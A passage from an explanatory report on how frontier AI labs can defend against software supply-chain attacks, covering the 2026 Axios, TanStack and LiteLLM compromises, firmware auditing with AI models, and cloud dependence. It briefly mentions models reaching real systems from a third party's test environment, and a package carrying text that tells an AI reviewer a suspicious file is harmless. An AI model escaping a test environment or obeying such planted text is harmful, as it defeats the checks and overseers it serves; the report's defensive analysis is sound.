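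A lab can also pay for the work upstream, which is the only one of these choices that protects other users too. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and four other organisations. In April Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, along with $4 million in donations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a further $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers.

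Most of this money is in credits for AI use. Credits help if a model can test reports and draft patches, but a maintainer can't pay rent with them. Direct support contracts give maintainers an income. Stenberg offers curl's paying customers security fixes for whatever old version they run, and he warned them about the high-severity flaw before its details became public. Yet no company signed up during the July break, when only paying customers could count on support. Money also can't revive a project whose maintainer has lost interest, and it may not persuade a maintainer who believes the reported flaw is a feature.

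### Could a lab simply maintain its own copies?

A frontier lab has models that write most of its code, so it can fix a flaw in a dependency without waiting for volunteers, at least when the patch is short-lived. The lab can repair its copy on the day it finds the flaw, offer the patch upstream, and drop its own version once the official release includes the fix.

Permanent copies are harder to maintain, because the lab has to keep merging upstream's changes into each copy for as long as it uses it. If a lab kept its own copies of 1,000 projects that changed as fast as curl did in the 70 days before version 8.22.0, it would have about 7,500 changes to consider every day. Many projects change more slowly, though the Linux kernel changes much faster. Models could do most of the merging, but the lab would still have to test the results, because a subtle mistake can ruin a long training run.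 If the Mythos scan of curl is typical, a lab that patched everything its model flagged would also make many changes that add little security, since only one of the scan's five findings was a vulnerability.

A private version also has fewer users to notice its faults. When thousands of companies run the same release, one company's crash report can lead to a fix for all of them. The lab has to find any bugs it introduces into its own copy without that help.

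Private copies are therefore most justified for the few components that face the internet or protect the weights, where fast patching matters most. Speed will matter more as projects change how they handle reports. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to submit low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues, and Stenberg (2026) notes that details may now be visible in its repository several weeks before the fix is released. A lab that watches the repository can patch its own copy during those weeks.

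## Malicious packages and breached suppliers

An accidental flaw can sit unfixed in a package for 20 years without harming anyone, but a malicious package is harmful from the day it appears. An attacker gains the ability to publish updates to a trusted project, adds code that steals passwords and keys, and releases it as an ordinary update. Developers and automated systems then install it themselves. This is a supply-chain attack, a break-in that reaches its target through a supplier, tool or package the target trusts.

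Code audits rarely stop these attacks, partly because an audit can't find harmful code that an attacker adds afterward. The harmful code may also never appear in the source repository, where auditors usually look. Programmers download finished packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and the registry's copy can differ from the source. The harmful code often runs during installation, before anyone has read it.

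### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

Axios, a free JavaScript library for sending web requests, has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published two versions of Axios containing a backdoor. The versions stayed available for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

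An automated OpenAI job downloaded one of the malicious versions and ran it. The job was part of the signing process for OpenAI's Mac applications and had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two Codex programs. A signing certificate lets a company mark software as its own, so a thief could use it to make malware look like the ChatGPT app.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate, because of the order and timing of the job's steps. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, its systems or its intellectual property, or altered its software. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their apps.

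OpenAI blames two faults in the job's configuration. The job used a floating tag, a label that can point to different code over time, and it set no minimum age for new packages. An AI auditor could have found both faults before the attack, because OpenAI controlled the configuration, but not the malware, which did not exist yet.

### TanStack and two OpenAI employees' devices

TanStack is a family of open-source packages for building web applications. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

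The attacker did this without stealing an npm key. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) explains that the attacker first proposed a code change, which TanStack's automation built to measure its size. During that build, the attacker's code planted files in a cache of reusable build files. When maintainers later accepted unrelated changes, the project's release job loaded the planted files from the same cache. The malware then used the job's permission to publish.

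On any computer that installed an affected version, the malware collected keys for cloud services, GitHub and remote logins. It also tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained. An outside researcher reported the attack after about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alerts of its own, and npm's rules prevented it from withdrawing most of the packages because other software depended on them. TanStack had to wait hours for npm's staff to remove them.

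The attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories these employees could open and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI does not say whether the attackers took any certificates, but it replaced them all. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials.

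After the Axios attack, OpenAI had sped up work on controls such as a minimum age for new packages. It was introducing them in phases, and 41 days after that attack the two devices still lacked the settings that would have blocked the download.

### From a security scanner to a data supplier

The third case began with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner that Aqua Security maintains and thousands of software projects run automatically. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to late February 2026, when someone stole an access token from Trivy's automation. Aqua announced the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials. But it didn't replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

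On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. The genuine scan still ran afterwards and gave normal results, so users saw no sign of trouble.

LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, was one of the projects that ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three mistakes. LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, it ran every step of its build in one shared environment, and it kept long-lived publishing keys there. The malicious scanner could therefore read the keys. On 24 March the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so even a perfect audit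 of it would not have found the malicious code.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro reports about three hours. A researcher found the malware by accident because a bug in it crashed machines. In August, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

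One victim was Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach and its link to LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed it had taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records, and it published samples. Mercor would not answer questions about these claims.

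Trivy was useful to attackers because a scanner needs to read so much of the system it checks. AI auditing agents need similar access, so a lab that runs one in its build pipeline gives attackers another target. The lab should keep publishing keys and signing certificates where the agent cannot access them.

### Suppliers that hold a lab's data

To order training data, a lab has to tell the supplier what it wants its model to learn. A company like Mercor may know this about several competing labs. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the Mercor breach may have exposed the labs' training methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, citing Wired, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects.

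Contractors' personal data can also reveal a lab's work. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) describes at least seven lawsuits over a breach that exposed data including biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. A screenshot taken during a task might show what a lab is training its model to do.

Also in April, a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor. The group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks.

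Anthropic found no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web. It later said it had revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. The link to Mercor rests on Bloomberg's reporting. If that reporting is right, a theft from a free security scanner helped strangers reach a closely guarded model, and none of the reported steps required a flaw in Anthropic's code.

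Services that measure or test how people use a website create a similar dependence. On 16 November attackers exploited a flaw in the sign-up process of Optimizely, a website-testing company, and inserted malicious code into scripts that its customers load on their pages. The code ran on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, according to Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026). A customer that audited its own website would have found only the line that loads Optimizely's script.

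A lab can limit the damage by sending each supplier less data, asking it to delete the data after use, and giving it access that expires. It can also set conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to use an isolated environment, normally with no internet access, and to verify it before every evaluation. Anthropic introduced these rules after its models reached real systems from a third party's test environment where someone had left internet access open. Data suppliers are harder to restrict because they can't write good training tasks without knowing what the lab wants.

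### Package controls and how they fail

The attacks on Axios, TanStack and LiteLLM tested most of the usual defences against malicious packages. A second attack on LiteLLM, in October, tested them again after the company had rebuilt its release process.

| Malicious release | Date (2026) | Time before removal or discovery | How the attacker published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | Blocked after about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 3 hours (Trend Micro) | Stolen publishing keys |
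| Axios 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 | 31 March | Removed after about 3 hours | Maintainer's hijacked account |
| TanStack, 84 versions | 11 May | Discovered after about 20 minutes, removed later | The project's own release job |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | Removed from PyPI after about 2 hours | The project's own release pipeline |

**Waiting periods.** A lab can set its tools to reject any release less than, say, a week old. Even a one-day wait would probably have kept out all four attacks in the table. But waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. Security firms can find it by scanning new releases without installing them on a real system, but the researcher who found the March LiteLLM malware did so because he had installed it. If everybody waited a week, accidental discoveries like his would come a week later. Attackers could also write malware that does nothing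 suspicious until the wait is over.

Waiting also delays security fixes. A lab therefore needs a quick way to make exceptions, and attackers may try to disguise malware as an urgent patch.

**Pinned versions.** Pinning means telling a system to install one exact version of a package. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected by the March attack because its build used pinned packages. Pinning to a version label is weaker because the label can be redirected to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's labels. Pinning to a hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, is safer because any change to the code produces a different hash.

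Pins must also cover the packages that other packages bring in. GitGuardian, a security company cited by The Hacker News, found 1,750 Python packages that would have pulled in the malicious LiteLLM versions automatically. A lab eventually has to update its pins to get fixes, so pinning mostly lets it choose when to take the risk.

**Provenance checks.** A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source repository and build process produced a package. Checking for attestations would have helped with the malicious Axios releases, which lacked them, according to the security blog AutoDoc Security Notes. Genuine Axios releases carried them.

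The malicious TanStack packages all had valid attestations, the first documented case on npm according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The malware ran inside TanStack's real release job and published under that job's identity, so the attestations correctly named TanStack's build process as the source but could not show that the process had loaded files from a poisoned cache. In August attackers published ten more malicious npm versions with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

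The system that issues publishing permissions can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one in the npm feature that lets a project's build process publish without a stored key. Signing keys are another weak point. Novaknown reports that in November someone uploaded two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents, apparently after stealing a key to Microsoft's internal signing service.

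**Short-lived credentials.** A publishing key that expires within minutes is useless to a thief who finds it a month later. LiteLLM planned to adopt such keys after the attackers stole its long-lived ones in March. TanStack already used short-lived credentials, but they didn't help because the malware was running in the release job and could use them immediately.

A lab also has to find and cancel its older keys. In May LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October an attacker used the key to obtain tokens that controlled LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then used stolen tokens to both submit and approve the malicious release, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire,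 2026). Requiring approval adds little protection if the same attacker can submit a release and approve it.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's official pipeline then built and signed the malicious version. This time the Docker images contained the malware too. Users downloaded the package about 49,000 times, and within hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

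**Isolated build machines.** If LiteLLM had run Trivy on a machine without publishing keys, the March attackers would have needed another way to get them. LiteLLM has since separated its tests, security scans and publishing. Such separation has to be thorough. TanStack's engineers tried to keep outsiders' code away from trusted jobs by restricting permissions, but this failed because the restrictions did not cover the shared cache.

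Isolation can also limit where a machine sends data. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for malware to send stolen keys to an attacker. This is safer than blocking only known malicious addresses, because new malware can use new ones. Employees' computers are harder to restrict, since people need the internet to do their jobs.

### Where AI review of incoming packages helps

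A model can read a new release before anyone installs it and compare it with the previous version and the public source. Some of this year's malware would have been easy to spot. LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained a 34-kilobyte file that was not in its repository, and each malicious TanStack package contained a 2.3-megabyte file of deliberately unreadable code. A simple program can flag an unexpected file, but a model can also judge whether a change makes sense, such as whether a library for building web pages has any reason to read cloud passwords.

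The review is most useful when a lab keeps its own internal copy of the registry and makes every machine install from it. The lab can then hold new releases there while the model reads them, and it no longer relies entirely on outsiders to find malware. Coding agents should also install from this copy, since they can add packages without a person checking. At least one lab already pays for outside scanning. Socket, which scans packages for malicious code, lists Anthropic as a customer.

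In August Amazon warned that generative AI was changing what malicious packages look like and that attackers had begun to probe AI-based code systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). A package could, for example, include text telling the reviewing model that a suspicious file is harmless. The model should therefore run in a sandbox without valuable credentials, and a lab should not skip its waiting period just because the model has approved a package.

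## Firmware, accelerator drivers and other closed vendor code

A lab can have a model read an open-source package before anyone installs it, but the software inside its servers' hardware mostly arrives as binaries, which are files of machine instructions without the source code that programmers wrote. Much of this software is firmware, which runs beneath the operating system. An intruder who takes over firmware may keep control even after the lab wipes the server and reinstalls everything above it, and security tools that run in the operating system may not detect the intrusion.

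### The layers beneath a training job

Training jobs run on accelerators, specialised processors that do most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA makes the most common ones, so the table describes its products where they differ from other makers'.

| Layer | Who holds the source | Who can issue a fix | What control of it gives an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | The chip maker | The chip maker | Access to the weights and data in the accelerator's memory |
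| Accelerator driver, which lets the operating system use the chip | NVIDIA, which publishes only the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the kernel | NVIDIA, though a lab can patch the published part | Control of the whole server |
| Network card firmware | The card maker, such as NVIDIA or Broadcom | The card maker | Power to read or redirect traffic between servers, and sometimes to read a server's memory |
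| Management controller, a small separate computer for running the server remotely | A firmware company such as AMI, and the server maker that adapts its code | The firmware company first, then the server maker | Power to restart the server, use its console and replace its software |
| Boot firmware, which starts the server | Anyone, for the open-source core (EDK II); server makers and their suppliers, for the rest | Usually the server maker | Control over everything that starts afterwards |

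A lab that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, also has the source code for that layer. If a lab rents its servers, it usually has to wait for the cloud provider to install fixes.

There is a lot of this code. Binarly (2026), a firmware security company, decompiled several binaries into C and counted the lines. A management controller's software, including its own operating system, came to 8.9 million lines, and a laptop's boot firmware came to 7.1 million. A standard build of the Linux kernel came to 6.5 million.

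### How auditing a binary differs from auditing source

An update routine's source code might contain a line that means "if this user is an administrator, accept the update". In the binary, that line might become an instruction that compares the 88th byte of a block of memory with the number 1, with no names or comments to explain it. A decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something like source code, can show the comparison but not that the byte records whether the user is an administrator. Decompilers also have trouble recovering a program's structure when the compiler has heavily optimised it or the vendor has deliberately scrambled it, according to the survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026).

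An auditor of binaries therefore has to work out what the code does before judging whether it is wrong. This matters most for missing checks, which don't make a program crash. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) studied 34 known bugs in Caliptra, an open-source security component for data-centre chips. Fifteen were faults such as missing authorisation or badly checked signatures. To recognise such a fault, an auditor has to know who is supposed to have permission, which is hard even with the source code and documentation.

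The bigger difference is that a lab usually can't install its own fix for a flaw it finds, even a correct one, because most modern devices accept only firmware digitally signed by the vendor.

### What 2026 models can do with binaries

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued that AI models perform best on software resembling their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They expected Mythos, used without special preparation, to be weakest on closed and unusual systems, such as medical device firmware and older embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). But they said an attacker who knew one of these fields well could make up for the model's weakness.

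Anthropic had already reported some success with closed software in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview reconstructed plausible source code from a binary, then searched the reconstruction for flaws and checked them against the original. It found flaws in closed browsers and operating systems, and firmware flaws that gave the researchers full control of smartphones. Vendors had not yet patched any of these, so Anthropic withheld the details.

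*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, May 2026) reports a more detailed test. The researchers gave agents 20 Windows components without source code, containing 64 vulnerable functions. Their own agent found all 64, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. The best conventional analysis tool found at most 35. Proving the flaws was harder. The researchers' agent produced a working demonstration in 67.5% of cases. Codex and Claude Code produced none in their default form, but became competitive when given specialised debugging tools.

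The same project found 39 zero-days in Windows, 8 of them in kernel drivers, and earned $203,000 in rewards. Accelerator drivers do a similar job, so the result probably applies to them to some extent. But Windows is an easier target than most firmware because Microsoft publishes the names of many internal functions.

Progress since then has been fast. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tested models from early 2026 and before, and the best found 49% of the backdoors that researchers had hidden in programs of about 40 megabytes. By October, according to Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026), OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in SRE-Bench, a test of understanding binaries, at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The Quesma test and SRE-Bench measure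 different skills, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also ran SRE-Bench with a large computing budget and without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. A frontier lab can do the same with its own models to examine its suppliers' firmware.

Results on firmware itself are less systematic, but they go against Schneier and Lie's prediction. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* that researchers at the security company Forescout found flaws in discontinued devices using generally available models on a limited budget. Nozomi Networks' *Firmware Archaeology Toolset* describes AI-assisted work that began with encrypted firmware and ended with a chain of flaws that could let an attacker take over the device remotely, without any action by its user.

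In the firmware experiments of *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents did best when they could study related open-source code, identify a suspected flaw there and then look for the same flaw in the binary. Agents that were simply asked to find flaws often guessed wrong. One reported a Bluetooth encryption flaw because the firmware contained blank keys, but recorded traffic showed that the device never used that part of the code.

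Schneier and Lie were therefore partly right about models without preparation, but too pessimistic about models with good tools. A well-equipped lab could probably audit most of the firmware in a training cluster, especially the parts that vendors built from Linux and other open-source code. But the best measurements come from Windows and ordinary programs, so nobody outside the vendors can say what share of the flaws in accelerator firmware a model would find. The lab would also have to wait for the vendor to fix any flaws it found.

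### Six months from discovery to firmware updates

A recently reported flaw in EDK II shows how long repairs can take even when the source is open. The flaw is in code that lets a server load its operating system over the network, which companies often use to set up many machines at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI pipeline found the flaw in May and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September. An attacker who can reach a server while it starts this way may be able to run code before the operating system loads. In Google's laboratory, the attack made a machine start an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should prevent this, was on.

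Anthropic's model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked. The affected package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. The EDK II project accepted the fix on 15 October, and the server maker HPE lists patched firmware dated 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Other makers' updates were still arriving in December. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

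A lab that owns several kinds of server has to track the fix for each model separately, as Abdullahi advises in *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (2026). In the meantime, it can turn off network boot on servers that don't need it and restrict who can reach the others while they restart.

### Ordinary bugs that a vendor could find

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's software for server management controllers. A faulty identity check let a remote attacker pass as an authorised user and take control of the server. AMI issued a patch, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware. Companies that use AMI's controllers include Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA, according to SecurityWeek.

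That June, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first management controller flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline three weeks later to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stop using the product.

An attacker who controls the management controller can usually take over the rest of the server. In a test, NVIDIA's security team got from the controller into the server's operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but the team notes that an intruder could have turned it off through the controller unless a password protected the firmware settings.

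Vendors' fixes sometimes fail. NVIDIA's researchers found three flaws in how controllers made by Supermicro, a large server maker, check new firmware. Supermicro issued fixes, and Binarly (2025) found a way around one of them. A related flaw defeated the controller's root of trust, the component meant to guarantee that its firmware is genuine. In January Binarly (2026) described two further flaws in the same checks. One resulted from another incomplete fix, and an attacker could use it to install firmware that survives a restart and to spread to other machines, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

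Some of the best testing of this firmware therefore comes from companies that buy or build on it. Supermicro credits the security team at CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, with finding another controller flaw. A frontier lab could do the same kind of work, and its findings would also protect every other buyer.

In July 2025 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to accelerators. The toolkit ran a privileged helper program with settings taken from the container, so a malicious container could take over the host machine and potentially expose every customer or project sharing it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in a new version, but its fix for an earlier toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, had been incomplete and needed a second patch.

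In October 2025 the French security firm Quarkslab described two flaws in the published part of NVIDIA's Linux driver that together let an ordinary user read and write the kernel's memory. NVIDIA has patched both. The source of the toolkit and of this part of the driver is public, though both are usually labelled "closed vendor code". A lab can therefore audit them with its own models and, if necessary, patch them before NVIDIA does.

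### Flaws that no code review removes

The first code a secure chip runs sits in read-only memory, which the factory writes once. An AI audit can find a mistake in that code, but the maker can fix it only if the audit happens before the chip is manufactured. MacDonald and colleagues point out that flaws in this code, or in the hardware design itself, remain in every device the maker has shipped.

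Other weaknesses come from the physics of memory. Memory chips store data as small, closely packed electrical charges, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the next row and flip a 0 to a 1. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto did this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation accelerator, in an attack they called GPUHammer. A single flipped bit in a model's weights reduced its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker had to run a program on the same accelerator as the victim, and the attack damaged the model without stealing it.

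NVIDIA's driver had no mistake for an auditor to find. The company advises customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair single-bit flips. On the A6000, this slowed some AI work by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The researchers saw no flips on the A100, a data-centre accelerator with a different type of memory, so the danger to a training cluster may be smaller.

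The third case concerns confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory so that even someone who controls the machine can't read it. The processor also provides attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running and with what protections. A lab that places its weights on somebody else's servers could check this statement before sending the decryption key.

Three teams broke parts of this protection in 2025 by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50, and WireTap and TEE.fail each used equipment that cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail worked on current Intel and AMD servers with the newest type of memory, and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker could use those keys to falsely attest that a server and its NVIDIA accelerator were protected.

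All three attacks worked because the processors are designed, for the sake of memory speed, to encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time. Someone with access to the connection can therefore recognise repeated values or put old ones back. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will resist attackers with physical access. A full fix requires new hardware, so for now a lab has to combine confidential computing with locked racks, guards and the other defences against the physical attack routes on RAND's list.

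Confidential computing also has ordinary bugs. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists flaws in AMD server processors, some in the part that isolates confidential programs. AMD and outside auditors found these, and server makers can distribute the fixes in firmware updates.

### Vendors audit their own code

The vendors are best placed to run an AI audit because they hold the source and can issue fixes, and some now have the models to do it. NVIDIA and Broadcom were among the launch partners of Project Glasswing, and Anthropic expected partners to test binaries as well as source code. If both vendors scan their firmware thoroughly, their customers only have to install updates to benefit.

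Security bulletins show customers which flaws a vendor has fixed and in which versions, but not how much of the firmware the vendor scanned, how many findings are waiting for a fix, or how many flaws the scan missed. A short bulletin could therefore mean clean code or a superficial search. The Glasswing partners' combined total of flaws doesn't show how many were in network cards or accelerators.

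Vendors could publish more about flaws in their own products. Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* reports that the model found 9 memory flaws in the kernel code of the company's security products and 17 new bugs in the underlying open-source code. The model also reconstructed four fixes by comparing an old binary with a new one. A lab can use this technique to check that an update repairs the flaw described in the bulletin. Attackers can also use it to learn about the flaw from the fix, which makes delaying an update more dangerous.

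### What the lab can do itself

In a **signed boot** (or secure boot), each piece of start-up software checks the digital signature of the next before running it. In a **measured boot**, each piece also records a hash of the next before running it. In the design that MacDonald and colleagues describe, the chip combines these hashes with its own secret to produce keys. Altered firmware leads to different keys, so a remote server that checks the chip's signed report can refuse to send the weights to that machine.

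Checking firmware measurements works well against an intruder who replaces firmware or a supplier who ships the wrong version. It doesn't show that genuine firmware is free of flaws. Measurement happens before the code runs, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in genuine firmware may leave the measurements unchanged. The lab also has to keep a list of acceptable versions and remove old ones, or a server with a publicly known flaw will continue to pass the check.

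Staff laptops and training jobs don't need to contact the management controllers directly, so the controllers can go on their own network, behind a gateway that only a few administrators can use. A remote attacker then can't reach a flaw like CVE-2024-54085 from the internet or the office. A server can usually still communicate with its controller through internal connections, so an intruder who already controls the server may be able to attack the controller that way.

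Many licences forbid customers to decompile a vendor's software, so before buying, a lab should negotiate permission to test it. The lab can also ask to inspect the source on the vendor's premises, require fixes within a set time, and specify how many years the vendor must supply updates. The discontinued devices in Forescout's study show why the last term matters. Frontier labs have more bargaining power than most customers because they place very large orders, but they have less when accelerators are scarce.

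A lab can read the code of open firmware and, if it controls the signing keys, install its own fixes. Caliptra is one example, and OpenBMC is an open alternative for management controllers. The pipeline that MacDonald and colleagues built found 64 previously unknown security bugs in Caliptra and two similar projects, all of which the maintainers confirmed. But it found only 17 of the 34 known Caliptra bugs with the strongest model tested on them. Open code also needs maintainers, as the unmaintained package in EDK II shows.

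**Scheduled downtime.** Most firmware updates require a restart, and a large training job stops if many of its servers do. In an invented example, a cluster has 80,000 accelerators, each worth $2 an hour, and every update stops the whole cluster for six hours, which costs $960,000. Updating each of the five layers separately four times a year would cost the lab about $19 million. Installing all five updates together once a quarter would cost about $4 million, but a fix may wait three months.

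A lab can install updates sooner by updating a few machines at a time while spare servers take over their work. It should first try each update on a small group, since a faulty one could disable thousands of servers at once. For an urgent flaw, it may be less disruptive to block attackers' route to it temporarily, for instance by closing off the management network, and install the update during the next planned downtime.

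## Weaknesses inherited from cloud and identity providers

A lab that rents its servers depends on the provider for firmware updates. The provider also writes and runs the software that divides its machines among customers, and it or another company runs the service the lab's staff use to log in. The lab can't read most of this software or fix the copies the providers run. Because many customers share it, a single flaw or stolen key can expose all of them at once.

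### Who protects what

Cloud providers and their customers split security work under what is called shared responsibility. The provider protects its buildings, its hardware and the software that runs the service, while the customer protects what it puts there, such as programs, data and user accounts, and has to choose safe settings. The split depends on the product. A lab that rents a plain server has to update the operating system itself, but a lab that buys an email service leaves almost everything except accounts and settings to the provider.

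The lab's own code audit covers only the lab's side of that line. For a lab that trains or serves models on rented machines, four things on the provider's side matter most.

| Provider's layer | What it does | What an intruder who controls it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation layer | Splits one physical server into several virtual machines and keeps them apart | Read the memory of the lab's machines, including any weights loaded there |
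| Control system | Creates, connects and deletes machines on customers' orders | Copy a disk, open a network connection or delete a cluster |
| Key storage | Holds the keys that encrypt stored data | Decrypt stolen copies of the weights |
| Staff access | Lets the provider's engineers repair all of the above | Anything that the engineer's permissions allow |

Several providers build their virtualisation layer on KVM, which is part of Linux, so a lab's model can search the public version for flaws. But the lab can't see what the provider has changed or check which version is running. It also has to rely on contracts and outside auditors' certificates for assurance about access by the provider's staff. Some providers let customers approve an engineer's access to their data, but the provider's own software enforces the approval requirement. Renting whole physical servers removes other customers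 from the machine, and sometimes the virtualisation layer too, but the provider's control system still manages the servers.

### Which labs rent from which providers

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its stock market prospectus, summarised in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It has also signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the three cloud companies compete with it and may learn about its business from its use of their machines.

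Anthropic's software spreads work across these suppliers, which helps if one runs short of capacity but doesn't make the weights safer. A thief needs only one copy, and can attack whichever supplier protects its copy least well.

OpenAI has a large infrastructure contract with Oracle, which recently finished raising the money for it (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI will also get 457 megawatts of capacity from TensorWave over six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026) and is leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). Customers can now use its models through all three major American clouds because Microsoft's exclusive licence ended earlier this year (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*,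 2026). If those clouds run the models on their own machines, each holds a copy of the weights.

Google runs its models mainly in its own data centres, so it can audit and repair many of the layers that Anthropic and OpenAI have to take on trust.

### How one login service can expose every customer

When an engineer signs in to her lab's code repository, the repository sends her browser to the identity provider, which checks her password and a second factor, such as a physical security key. The identity provider then issues a token, a short digital message containing her identity, her employer, the service the token is for and its expiry time.

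The identity provider signs the token with a secret key. The repository checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. It should then check the token's other details, and if they are right, it lets the user in.

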